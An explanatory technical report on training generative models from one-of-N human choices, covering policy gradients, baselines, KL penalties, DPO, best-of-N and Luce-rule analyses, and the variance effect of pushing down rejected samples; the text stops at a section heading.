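# Training generative models on one-of-N human choices: policy gradients, baselines and rejected samples

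## What one-of-N choice data are and how a generator is trained on them

Generative models, such as chatbots and image generators, can produce many different outputs for the same prompt. A developer who wants better outputs but cannot write a formula for "better" can show a person several of them side by side and ask which is best. A one-of-N choice is a record of the prompt, the N outputs and the person's answer. Developers use these records to make a model more likely to produce the kind of output that people pick. Most methods also make the model less likely to produce the outputs that people passed over. In practice this second change affects what the model learns, which is hard to understand because the downward pushes cancel on average when the model has just produced the samples.

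### The record

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI collected an early set of these choices for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They had a version of the language model GPT-2 write four continuations of each book excerpt. The excerpts were 32 to 64 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and each continuation was 24 tokens long. A labeler read the excerpt and its continuations and picked the one with the most positive sentiment in one task, or the most vivid physical description in another.

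Each record has the form (x, y_1, …, y_N, k), where x is the prompt, y_1 to y_N are the candidates and k is the index of the chosen one. It is often more convenient to replace k with a choice label c_i for each candidate, which is 1 for the chosen candidate and 0 for the others, so the labels in a group always sum to 1. The N−1 candidates that the person did not pick are called rejected, though they may still be good.

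Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers to choose among four candidates instead of two so that the time spent reading each prompt would yield more comparisons. Suppose the prompt is a 1,000-word article and each candidate is a 100-word summary. A labeler who chooses between two summaries reads 1,200 words and provides one comparison. With four summaries, the labeler reads 1,400 words and provides three comparisons, because the chosen summary beats each of the others.

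Companies that run image generators collect the same kind of record during ordinary use. Midjourney shows users several pictures for each request, and Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how such companies fine-tune their models on which picture the user selected.

A single pick does not record the winner's margin or the general quality of the group. If a judge would give four candidates marks of 9, 8, 8 and 7 out of ten, the data show only that the first candidate won. Marks of 9, 2, 1 and 1, or of 2, 1, 1 and 0, would produce the same record. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often just better than the alternatives shown, and that the candidates may all be correct or all be wrong. Because the labels sum to 1, a group of four always yields one chosen candidate and three rejected ones, even if all four answers are good or all four are bad.

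The pick also doesn't show how the person would rank the rejected candidates. Four candidates make six pairs, and the pick shows which candidate is preferred only in the three pairs that include the winner. One pick out of four carries at most 2 bits of information, while a full ranking carries up to about 4.6.

Other formats keep some of this detail. Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, lets them declare a tie. Some developers ask for a graded preference, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and a thumbs-up on a single response gives some indication of its absolute quality. But developers do not always use the extra detail. Lambert mentions work in which researchers collected answers on an eight-point scale, then reduced them to a binary signal before training. Some of the detail may also be unreliable. When Ziegler and colleagues asked people for absolute scores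 in early experiments, people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently, and on synthetic tasks comparisons were almost as useful as scores.

### The model as a distribution, and the score

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities along a continuation gives the probability of the whole, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. For an output y made of tokens t_1 to t_T,

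log π(y|x) = log π(t_1 | x) + log π(t_2 | x, t_1) + … + log π(t_T | x, t_1, …, t_{T−1}).

The policy, π, is the model treated as a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are roughly 10^113 possible continuations of 24 tokens, and the labeler sees four of them. The probabilities of all continuations sum to 1, so lowering the probability of one raises the combined probability of the others.

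Training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its probabilities. The score of candidate y_i, written s_i, is the gradient of log π(y_i|x) with respect to those parameters. It has one entry per parameter, equal to the rate at which the log-probability of y_i changes with that parameter. Moving the parameters a small step along s_i makes y_i more likely, and moving them a small step the opposite way makes it less likely.

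One fact about the score underlies almost everything that follows: averaged over the model's own samples, it is zero. The proof takes two lines, and uses only the rule that ∇ log π = ∇π / π:

E[s] = Σ π(y|x) ∇ log π(y|x) = Σ ∇π(y|x)

= ∇ Σ π(y|x) = ∇ 1 = 0,

where the sums run over all possible outputs y. Probabilities always add up to 1, whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum vanishes. The same argument works for a single token at any position in the text, with the sum running over the vocabulary.

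For example, suppose a model has two outputs, A and B, and one parameter θ. The probability of A is 1/(1+e^−θ), which is currently 0.8. The score of A is then 0.2 and the score of B is −0.8. The model produces A four times as often as B, but B's score is four times as large and has the opposite sign, so the average score is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.

Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, use the identity to explain what happens when every output earns the same reward of 1. There is nothing to learn, and the expected update is zero, but individual updates are not. In the toy model, each draw of A raises θ a little and each draw of B lowers it a lot, so the updates cancel only on average.

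The identity holds only if the samples come from the distribution whose score we take. Marek and Ryabinin show that even a small mismatch breaks it, such as when the software that generates the text runs the model at a lower numerical precision than the software that trains it. Sampling candidates from last month's model creates a larger mismatch of the same kind.

### Policy gradients and baselines

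Leave human choices aside for a moment and suppose that each output has an ordinary numerical reward r(x, y). The aim is to raise the expected reward, J = Σ π(y|x) r(x, y). Only π depends on the parameters, so

∇J = Σ r(x, y) ∇π(y|x) = Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) ∇ log π(y|x) = E[r s].

This is the policy gradient. Summing over 10^113 continuations is infeasible, but the last expression is an expectation over the model's own outputs, so a few samples give an unbiased estimate of it. We generate some outputs, multiply each score by its reward, and average. The method doesn't need the derivative of the reward, so the reward can come from any source, including a person.

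Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave the name REINFORCE to a class of algorithms of this type and showed that on average their updates follow the gradient of expected reward. In modern notation the update for one sample is

Δθ = α (r − b) s,

where α is the step size and b is the baseline, a number subtracted from the reward before it multiplies the score. The name is an acronym, and Lambert matches its parts to the formula: a "nonnegative factor" (α), an "offset reinforcement" (r − b) and a "characteristic eligibility" (the score). Programmers usually implement the update as a loss, −(r − b) log π(y|x), in which they hold r − b constant and let the software compute the gradient.

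A baseline b that does not depend on the sampled output leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the zero-mean identity gives E[b s] = b E[s] = 0. Individual updates can still differ greatly depending on b. For example, if three samples have rewards 7, 8 and 9, the update with b = 0 raises the log-probability of all three, the best slightly more than the others. With b = 8, the update raises the best and lowers the worst, and the middle sample contributes nothing. The term that lowers the worst is a push-down term, a part of the loss that lowers the probability of an output. The two versions agree when averaged over many draws, but they differ in how noisy their estimates are. The simplest baselines that Lambert lists are the average reward in a batch and a moving average over recent batches.

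### The reference model and the KL penalty

Nothing in the policy gradient keeps the model near its starting point. If the reward is even slightly wrong, as any stand-in for human taste will be, a long enough training run will produce outputs that earn a high reward but that nobody wants. Lambert calls it over-optimization when a model learns too much from a reward and gets worse outside the training distribution.

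The usual safeguard is a reference model, π_ref, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. Ziegler and colleagues replaced the reward r with

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

An output that has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference model has 2.3β subtracted from its reward. The average of the log-ratio over the model's own samples is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, hence the name "KL penalty". Lambert derives that the best possible policy under this penalty gives each output a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β), rather than always producing the single highest-reward output. An output that the reference model almost never produced therefore stays rare unless its reward is large compared with β.

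Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the outputs varied and within the range where the reward could be trusted. The penalty was also part of the task, since they asked labelers to judge style and relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic. Lambert notes that many developers now switch the penalty off in reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, where a program can check the answer. Human choices provide no such check, so the case for keeping the penalty is stronger when training on them.

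### Two routes from choices to a better generator

The older method uses a reward model. Ziegler and colleagues first trained a copy of the language model to score each candidate given its prompt, so that chosen candidates scored higher than rejected ones. They then sampled new continuations from the generator, scored them with the reward model and updated the generator with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a relative of REINFORCE that limits how much each update can change the generator's probabilities.

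A reward model lets developers train a generator on many more outputs than people have judged. The generator trained on 2 million scored outputs, with 5,000 human picks for the style tasks and 60,000 for summarization, or about 400 and 33 scored outputs per pick. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) add in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers can train the reward model with ordinary supervised learning and test it on its own. The weakness is that the generator changes during training, so its outputs grow less like the ones people judged. To address this, Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting picks during some runs and retrained the reward model 19 times.

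The direct route has no separate reward model. The training loss acts on the generator's probabilities for the candidates that the person saw, raising the chosen one's and, in most versions, lowering the rejected ones'. Kaufmann and colleagues say this approach was hardly used for a long time until language models revived it. The best-known method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), appeared in May 2023, and Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B among the models whose developers used it or a variant. DPO still fits a reward, a point that Lambert warns is commonly misread. The reward is implicit and equal to β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], so DPO removes the extra network and the stage of sampling and scoring.

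Some people wanted a direct route well before DPO. In September 2020, *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the reward-model route to summaries, prompting a short discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (2020). Rohin Shah, summarizing the paper there for his Alignment Newsletter, stressed the importance of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. When its weight was very low, the generator overfitted to the reward model and began to produce bad summaries. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist criticized OpenAI for conflating "two almost unrelated ideas". The first was to collect people's preferences between samples and tune the model towards them, and the second was a reinforcement learning technique for maximizing any score over whole outputs. That technique treats the reward as a black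 box, so it has nothing to do with preferences as such. The results looked good, but nostalgebraist could not tell which idea was responsible.

In the discussion that followed, nostalgebraist wished for a way to train on the preferences directly. nostalgebraist argued that people often dislike an output because of a few identifiable tokens, such as a made-up fact, and suggested having them mark those tokens, then training the model to make good tokens more likely and bad ones less likely. nostalgebraist said this was only the most obvious loss, and that similar ones might behave better in training.

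The direct route removes the reward model, which answers only one of the two complaints. It does not identify the offending token, because a one-of-N choice gives each candidate a single label, and that label multiplies the summed score of all 24 tokens alike. Marking tokens would fix this but requires collecting different data. The direct route also cannot extend existing labels to new candidates, so these need new human picks. That tempts developers to reuse old candidates, for which the zero-mean identity no longer holds.

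The rest of this report is mainly about the direct route. Its most literal form uses the REINFORCE update with the choice label c_i as the reward.

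## Deriving the training loss from a single choice

An ordinary reward depends only on the prompt and the output, but a choice label also depends on the other candidates. The same summary may get a 1 in a weak group and a 0 in a strong one. Before using the label as a reward, we need to know what it measures on average. The formulas below are for a single prompt, so they omit x.

### From the pick to the loss

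Suppose we freeze a copy of the model and draw N−1 outputs from it. We draw one more output, y, from the model in training, and show a person all N in random order. The choice probability p(y) is the chance that the person picks y. The objective is the chance that the new sample wins, averaged over everything the model might produce:

J = Σ π(y) p(y).

Only π(y) depends on the parameters here, because p(y) involves just the person and the frozen copy. The steps that gave the policy gradient for an ordinary reward therefore work again:

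∇J = Σ p(y) ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) p(y) ∇ log π(y) = E[p(y) s(y)].

Nobody knows p(y), but the pick provides a rough estimate of it. Before the first update the model and its copy are identical, so any of the N candidates can play the part of the new sample. Candidate y_i has label 1 with probability p(y_i) and label 0 otherwise, so the average of c_i for a given y_i is p(y_i), and c_i s_i is an unbiased estimate of ∇J. A group contains N such estimates. Adding them up and subtracting a baseline from each label gives the estimator

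g = Σ_i (c_i − b) s_i,

and the corresponding loss, in which the weights c_i − b again count as constants, is

L = −Σ_i (c_i − b) log π(y_i).

With four candidates and b = 1/4, the chosen candidate has weight 3/4 and each rejected one has weight −1/4.

The opponents must be frozen, because if they changed along with the new sample, J would always equal 1/N and its gradient would be zero. The human picks one of N samples, so when all N come from the same model, each wins with probability 1/N on average, whatever the parameters are. J also can't be used to track progress, since it returns to 1/N each time a newer copy of the model replaces the old one. Tracking progress requires a fixed opponent, such as the reference model.

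The value of L is also a poor guide to performance. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of its Spinning Up course on reinforcement learning, warns that a policy-gradient loss has the right gradient only at the current parameters and on samples from them. After the first step, "there is no more connection to performance". If b is positive, L contains the term b log π(y_i) for each rejected candidate, so L falls to minus infinity as the probability of any rejected candidate goes to zero, even if the chosen candidate has not become more likely.

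One argument for maximizing a win rate rather than an average reward is that people's choices do not determine the reward's scale. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) proves that a win rate against some fixed distribution of opponents is the only kind of evaluation that is consistent with both people's preferences and how often the model produces each output. Average reward is equivalent to a transformed win rate if people follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one output to another depends on the difference between their rewards, but people may not choose that way.

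The estimator also relies on the score, which measures how each parameter affects a candidate's probability. Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, don't use the score. They perturb the parameters at random, ask people to compare outputs from the perturbed and unperturbed models, and use the answers to estimate how much the perturbation helped. Each comparison gives information about only one random direction, and their bound on the error grows with the number of parameters.

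### Why the baseline cancels

As with an ordinary reward, the zero-mean identity removes any constant b from the expected gradient:

E[g] = N·E[p(y) s(y)] − b·N·E[s(y)] = N·E[p(y) s(y)].

Setting b = 0 leaves only the chosen candidate in the loss, which becomes −log π(y_k), the usual loss for imitating an example. So on fresh data, a loss that lowers the probability of the N−1 rejected candidates has the same expected gradient as one that leaves them out.

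The rejected candidates also carry information. The N scores sum to zero on average, so the summed score of the rejected candidates is, on average, minus the score of the chosen one. Lowering the probability of the rejected candidates with weight b therefore contributes b·E[s_k] to the expected gradient, and the chosen candidate, with its weight reduced to 1−b, contributes the rest. With b = 1, the chosen candidate drops out of the loss and the model learns only from the rejected candidates, but the expected gradient is still the same.

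The same reasoning covers losses that do not have the form (c_i − b). If the chosen candidate has weight u and each rejected one has weight −v, the expected gradient is (u + v)·E[s_k]. Adding a term to the imitation loss that lowers the probability of rejected candidates, without reducing the weight on the chosen one, therefore makes the average step larger but does not change its direction.

On fresh data, then, push-down terms that come from the baseline affect only the noise, increasing or reducing it depending on b. This holds only if the candidates are independent samples from the current model and b does not depend on which outputs came up, though b may differ between prompts. With reused candidates, b also changes the direction of the update.

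### A chooser who always picks the best

Output y turns up N·π(y) times per group on average, and each appearance wins with probability p(y). The chosen output therefore has the distribution

q(y) = N·π(y)·p(y),

and the expected gradient is Σ q(y) s(y), the gradient for imitating samples from q. If a sufficiently flexible model trained to convergence on picks from the frozen copy, it would end up as q. What q looks like depends on how people choose.

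Take a person who always picks the candidate with the highest reward, and suppose there are no ties. Output y wins if all N−1 others are worse. Writing F(r) for the probability that a sample has reward r or less, p(y) = F(r(y))^(N−1), and

q(y) = N·π(y)·F(r(y))^(N−1).

This is the best-of-N distribution, which also results from sampling N outputs and returning the one with the highest reward. Training on picks moves the model towards producing in one attempt what would otherwise take N attempts and a judge. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) shows that a best-of-N sample beats an ordinary one with probability N/(N+1), or 80% for N = 4. No distribution with the same KL divergence from the original can improve on that win rate by as much as one percentage point.

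The formula fails when the same output can appear twice in a group. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact version for discrete outputs with distinct rewards: q(y) is the probability that all N samples have reward r(y) or less, minus the probability that all N have reward less than r(y). The two versions nearly agree for long texts, where repeats are rare, but we need the exact one for a model with only a few possible outputs.

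Suppose a model has three outputs, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. A is the best and C the worst. A person sees four samples and picks the best, choosing uniformly at random among identical copies. C wins only if all four samples are C, which has probability 0.3⁴ = 0.0081. The chance that no sample is A is 0.9⁴ = 0.6561, so A wins 34.4% of the time and B wins the remaining 64.8%. Dividing each output's win probability by 4π(y), the expected number of copies of y among the four samples, gives its choice probability. A's is below 1 only because the person sometimes picks another copy of A.

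| Output | π | Share of picks, q | Choice probability, p | Average total weight, b = 1/4 | Average total weight, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (best) | 0.1 | 0.344 | 0.860 | +0.244 | −0.056 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.270 | +0.048 | −1.752 |
| C (worst) | 0.3 | 0.008 | 0.007 | −0.292 | −1.192 |

The last two columns give the total weight c_i − b that each output receives in an average group. With b = 0 the total is q. This baseline pushes every output up, even C, while b = 1 pushes every output down, even A. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, the change in each output's probability also depends on the pushes on the others. Suppose the model has one adjustable number per output, a logit, and sets the probabilities in proportion to the exponentials of the logits. The expected gradient for each logit is then q(y) − π(y) under all three baselines, which is +0.244 for A, +0.048 for B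 and −0.292 for C. With b = 0, C falls because A and B are pushed up more strongly, and with b = 1, A rises because the others are pushed down more strongly.

B's logit rises even though the person rejects B 73% of the times it appears, so a single rejection means little. The logit rises because B wins 27% of the time, which is above the 25% average for a candidate in a group of four. In a model of this kind, an output's logit rises exactly when p(y) is above 1/N.

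Now suppose the model fits q completely, generates new candidates and repeats the process. The second round picks the best of four winners, each the best of four, so it amounts to best-of-16. A's probability rises from 10% to 34% after one round, 81% after two and 99.9% after three.

### BoNBoN and training for best-of-N

Gui and colleagues tested whether a language model can learn the best-of-N distribution from samples. They drew eight completions from Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, for each prompt in a dialogue task and a summarization task, and used a public reward model in place of a human judge. Training the model to imitate the winning completions should, at its optimum, produce the best-of-N distribution, but in practice it improved the model only marginally.

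Their remedy, BoNBoN, adds a second term that uses the best and worst completions of each group. The log-probability gap between the two is larger under the best-of-N distribution than under the original model by a known average amount, about 18.2 for eight candidates, and the term penalizes deviations from that amount. Training on this term alone can lower the probabilities of both completions, as long as the worst one falls further, and Gui and colleagues found that very long responses then tended to gain the lost probability. The imitation term prevents this by keeping the best completion likely. The combined loss gave a much better trade-off between win rate and unwanted change than the methods it was compared with. DPO and a related pairwise method could reach similar win rates, but at settings that nearly doubled the average response length.

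This is consistent with the equal-expectation result, which assumes that completions are sampled from the current model. Here they all came from the original model, so the assumption no longer held after the first update. The second term also requires knowing which candidate was worst, which a one-of-N choice reveals only when N = 2.

*Compute Aligned Training* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) uses a related calculation to train a model that does well when its users draw N samples and keep the best. For reinforcement learning, it multiplies each sample's reward signal by N·P^(N−1), where P is the probability of a worse output. This is the best-of-N factor again, but here the selection still takes place after training. Training for the best of N samples can reduce accuracy on a single attempt. On mathematics problems, Ousherovitch and Tewari trained one model to get at least one correct answer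 in 64 attempts. It solved 67.6% of the problems with 64 attempts and 13.5% with one, compared with 59.8% and 15.8% for a conventionally fine-tuned model.

### A chooser who follows Luce's rule

People do not always pick the best candidate. A common model of this is Luce's rule, under which a person picks each candidate with probability proportional to exp(r). *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) applies the rule to models that train on their own selected outputs. It uses JourneyDB as a real example. Midjourney users choose one of four images to enlarge, and JourneyDB collects only the enlarged ones. Training on JourneyDB therefore cannot push down rejected candidates and in effect must use b = 0.

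Under Luce's rule the chosen output has distribution q(y) = π(y)·H(y), where

H(y) = E[ N·exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + Σ_j exp(r(y_j))) ],

and the sum runs over N−1 other samples from the model. As N grows, the average in the denominator settles down and H(y) approaches exp(r(y)) / E[exp(r)]. This limit is the optimal policy under a KL penalty with β = 1, so picks from large groups reproduce the target of penalized reinforcement learning without any explicit penalty. Ferbach and colleagues also point out that H(y) is always below N, which makes a small group a form of regularization: with four candidates, no output can become more than four times as likely in one round.

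If A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, a Luce chooser who sees four samples picks A 19.9% of the time, B 65.3% and C 14.8%. As the group grows, the shares approach 27.7%, 61.1% and 11.2%. A chooser who always picks the best would pick A nearly every time in a large enough group. Adding candidates helps an inconsistent chooser only up to a point, because the extra copies of B and C also get picked. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the KL divergence between the limit and the distribution for N candidates shrinks in proportion to 1/N, though it takes more candidates to get close when exp(r) varies widely between outputs.

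Repeating the process removes the ceiling. Ferbach and colleagues show that refitting the model to the picks for t rounds, with very large groups, is equivalent to a KL penalty with β = 1/t. For any N above 1, the model converges to the highest-reward outputs it could already produce, and its outputs no longer differ in reward. These results assume that users' preferences stay fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets preferences drift towards what the model shows users. An output that starts with most of the probability and already closely matches users' preferences then takes over permanently, provided that users can tell it apart from every other output.

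### Yu's analysis of updates from comparisons

The results for repeated rounds assume that the model fits the picks completely each time. Developers normally take small gradient steps instead, and *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) analyzes this case. In its setup, a judge compares every pair in a group, and each candidate's weight is the average of its results, counting +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. The expected update is the gradient of the win rate (wins minus losses) against a frozen copy of the current policy. For groups of two without ties, this is the one-of-N update with b = 1/2, apart from a factor of 2.

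Yu first considers a model with one logit per output, where each output has a fixed reward. The expected update is zero exactly when all the outputs the model produces have the same reward, since none of them then wins more often than it loses. Wei and colleagues find the same condition for Luce picks when preferences are fixed. A model that produces only mediocre outputs can satisfy this condition, but it is unstable because a better output that gains a small probability wins almost every comparison, so its probability grows. A model that produces only the best outputs is stable because training lowers the probability of any worse output.

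Moving from mediocre outputs to the best ones can be slow, because the growth rate starts out proportional to ε². The best outputs may even become less likely at first. In one of Yu's examples, two outputs with reward 3 share 5.6% of the probability, an output with reward 1 has 68%, and the rest have reward 0. The reward-1 output beats the reward-0 outputs often enough that it gains probability at the expense of the two best. Yu found cases like this in 3.2% of 200,000 random combinations of rewards and policies. By contrast, complete refitting to best-of-N picks makes a rare best output almost N times as likely in a single round.

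If rewards are random, the update can favor the output with the lower mean reward. Yu compares an option that always earns 0 with one that earns 1 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise. The risky option has a mean of −1.1, but it wins nine comparisons out of ten, so training moves towards it. The same would happen if nine people in ten mildly preferred an output that the tenth found terrible, because a pick does not record how strong the preference is.

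All-pairs labels contain more information about the rejected candidates than a single pick does. Yu's weights for four candidates without ties are +1, +1/3, −1/3 and −1, so training raises the probability of the second-best candidate. A single pick with b = 1/4 gives the second-best and the worst candidate the same weight, −1/4. The expected weights also differ. If an output is better than a fraction F of the model's samples, its expected weight is 2F − 1 with all-pairs labels, regardless of group size. With one pick and a judge who always chooses the best, it is proportional to N·F^(N−1) − 1. The expected weight is therefore positive for every output above the median with all-pairs labels, but only for outputs better than about 63% of the model's samples when the judge picks one of four, and about 83% when the judge picks one of sixteen.

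## How the baseline changes the variance of the gradient

With fresh candidates, every constant baseline gives the same expected update, so the only reason to prefer one is that it makes the gradient estimate less noisy. Each training step estimates the gradient from a limited number of picks, and the more these estimates vary, the more picks it takes to make progress. Variance here means the sum of the variances of the gradient's entries, one for each parameter.

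### The best baseline for an ordinary reward

The REINFORCE estimate from one sample is (r − b)s. Its mean does not depend on b, so the baseline with the lowest variance is the one that minimizes the average squared length of the estimate. Writing ‖s‖² for the sum of the squared entries of the score,

E‖(r − b)s‖² = E[r²‖s‖²] − 2b·E[r‖s‖²] + b²·E‖s‖².

This is a parabola in b, with its lowest point at

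b* = E[r‖s‖²] / E‖s‖².

*Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning* (Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter, 2004) derives this baseline for a more general class of problems and shows that any other constant b adds E‖s‖²·(b − b*)² to the variance. The best baseline, b*, is the average reward weighted by ‖s‖². Outputs with large scores count for more because the same change in the baseline changes their parameter updates more. This average equals the unweighted mean reward only if the reward and ‖s‖² are uncorrelated.

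The mean reward can be a poor baseline. In the two-output model from earlier, A has probability 0.8 and score 0.2, while B has probability 0.2 and score −0.8. Suppose A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0. The mean reward is 0.8, but b* is 0.2. With b = 0.2, both outputs give an estimate of exactly 0.16, so the variance is zero. The variance is 0.0064 with no baseline and 0.0576, nine times as large, with the mean reward as the baseline.

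The average reward was long the intuitive choice of baseline. Weaver and Tao (2001) recount in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* that Sutton proposed it in 1984 without an analytical argument, and that Williams found no grounds for choosing among baselines. In 1990 Dayan solved the two-output case, where the best baseline weights each output's reward by the probability of the other output. Weaver and Tao proved that the average is optimal in a different setting, where a system acts repeatedly and credits each action with all the reward that follows. Most of that reward has little to do with the action, so it is nearly uncorrelated with the size of the action's score. A language model that writes one answer and receives one reward is closer to Dayan's case.

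Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, describe the expected reward for a prompt as the baseline that minimizes variance, without mentioning that this depends on the correlation. The error may not matter much in practice. *Variance Reduction For Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines* (2022) gives examples in which the optimal baseline is arbitrarily better than the expected reward, but finds that the two usually reduce variance by similar amounts.

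For language models, the main reason to expect a correlation between ‖s‖² and reward is response length. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, point out that ‖s‖² grows with length, because the score is a sum over tokens, and that longer responses tend to earn higher rewards. The best baseline should then lie above the mean reward. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline*, assume that ‖s‖² is proportional to length and use a length-weighted average of the rewards as the baseline.

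Suppose half of a model's answers have 100 tokens and are correct 20% of the time, while the other half have 300 tokens and are correct 60% of the time. The mean reward is 0.4 and the length-weighted baseline is 0.5. Under Hao and colleagues' assumption, the length-weighted baseline is the best one. Compared with it, using the mean makes the average squared norm of the gradient estimate 4% higher, and using no baseline doubles it. Length and reward would have to be more strongly correlated than in this example for the mean to be "far from optimal", as Han and Hu warn it may be.

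Length is also only a rough guide to the size of the score. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, point out that computing the exact size for each token would require a separate backward pass (the computation that turns a loss into a gradient). They propose a substitute that takes less computation, the squared gradient with respect to the model's logits, which equals 1 − 2π(t) + Σ π(v)² for a token t, where the sum runs over the vocabulary. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.99 contributes at most 0.0002, while one of two tokens with probability 0.5 each contributes 0.5. A long passage of predictable text may therefore add less noise than a few unpredictable words.

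*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues that noisy gradients are less of a problem in fine-tuning than in reinforcement learning from scratch, because a pretrained model concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step. Li and colleagues, who work on long reasoning problems, blame gradient variance for runs that improve for hundreds of steps and then collapse. Both can be right, since even small contributions to the variance from each token add up over thousands of tokens.

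### The best baseline for one pick

Because exactly one choice label in a group is 1, the estimator Σ (c_i − b) s_i simplifies to

g = s_k − b·S,

where s_k is the score of the chosen candidate and S is the sum of all N scores. S does not depend on which candidate the person picked, and its mean is zero, so subtracting a multiple of it affects only the noise. The average squared length is again a parabola:

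E‖g‖² = E‖s_k‖² − 2b·E[s_k·S] + b²·E‖S‖²,

with its minimum at

b* = E[s_k·S] / E‖S‖².

Subtracting a small multiple of S reduces the gradient's variance because s_k is one of the terms in S, so the two share some noise. If the multiple is too large, it adds too much noise from the other N−1 scores.

The denominator is easy to find. The candidates are independent and their scores have mean zero, so E‖S‖² = N·v, where v = E‖s‖² is the average squared size of one score. The numerator depends on how people choose. The simplest assumption is that the choice has nothing to do with the scores. The chosen candidate's score then has the same average squared size as any other and is uncorrelated with the rest, so E[s_k·S] = v and

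E‖g‖² = v·(1 − 2b + N·b²).

The minimum is at b = 1/N, where the factor in brackets is 1 − 1/N. If the choice were completely unrelated to the scores, as assumed, the expected gradient would be zero and there would be nothing to learn. The assumption is still a reasonable approximation when a single pick only weakly indicates the right direction and most of the estimate is noise.

The table shows the factor for several group sizes. A value of 2 means twice the variance of training on the chosen candidate alone.

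| Candidates, N | b = 0 | b = 1/N | b = 1/2 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 3 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.88 | 2 | 7 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.94 | 4 | 15 |

A baseline reduces the variance only if it lies between 0 and 2/N, a range that narrows as the group grows. The column for b = 1/2 matters in practice because it is easy to use this baseline by accident. A programmer who gives the chosen candidate a reward of +1 and each rejected one −1, with no further baseline, is using weights of 2(c_i − 1/2), which is the estimator with b = 1/2 and a doubled step size. For pairs, this is the best baseline. With four candidates it is no better than ignoring the rejected ones, and with sixteen it needs about four times as many picks as ignoring them would to reach the same precision.

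The three-output example from the previous section is a demanding test of the approximation, because the person always picks the best of four and the choice therefore depends heavily on the scores. The exact b* is 0.222, whereas the approximation gives 0.25. Relative to b = 0, the exact variance is 0.77 at b = 1/4, 1.13 at b = 1/2 and 3.60 at b = 1, compared with 0.75, 1 and 3 in the table. Using b = 1/4 instead of the exact optimum raises the variance by only half a percent.

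A preference for long answers also changes the optimal baseline, b*. If the chosen candidate's squared score is 20% larger than average and its score remains uncorrelated with the others, b* becomes 1.2/N, or 0.3 for a group of four. Using 1/N, or 0.25, instead increases the variance by only about 1%, so a developer gains little by estimating b* more precisely.

### What a rejected candidate is worth

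The benefit of the baseline shrinks as N grows because each rejected candidate provides less information. If the chosen candidate has an expected score of G, the expected scores of the rejected candidates sum to −G, which is −G/(N−1) each. A rejected candidate's score is about as noisy as the chosen candidate's, but its signal is N−1 times weaker. The number of samples needed to detect a signal grows with the inverse square of its strength, so a rejected candidate provides 1/(N−1)² as much information as the chosen one, or 1/9 in a group of four and 1/225 in a group of sixteen.

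Together, the N−1 rejected candidates reduce the variance as much as 1/(N−1) of an additional chosen candidate would. Changing the baseline from b = 0 to b = 1/N therefore has the same effect on the variance as collecting N/(N−1) times as many picks. That is twice as many for pairs, a third more for groups of four and 7% more for groups of sixteen.

Setting b = 1/N takes more computing than b = 0, because the software runs a backward pass for all N candidates instead of only the chosen one. Whether this is worthwhile depends on whether picks or computing power are scarcer. If an image company has more user picks than it can process, it can use sixteen backward passes on the chosen images from sixteen different groups, which cuts the variance to a sixteenth. Using them on one whole group of sixteen cuts it by only 6%. If a developer pays people to read sixteen summaries before each pick, the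 equivalent of 7% more picks may easily be worth the extra computing.

A developer can also use only some of the rejected candidates. In a group of four, adding one rejected candidate, picked at random and given a third of the chosen candidate's weight with the opposite sign, lowers the variance factor to 0.9 after adjusting for step size. This takes two backward passes instead of four but loses a little over half of the reduction in variance.

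### Group mean, leave-one-out and GRPO

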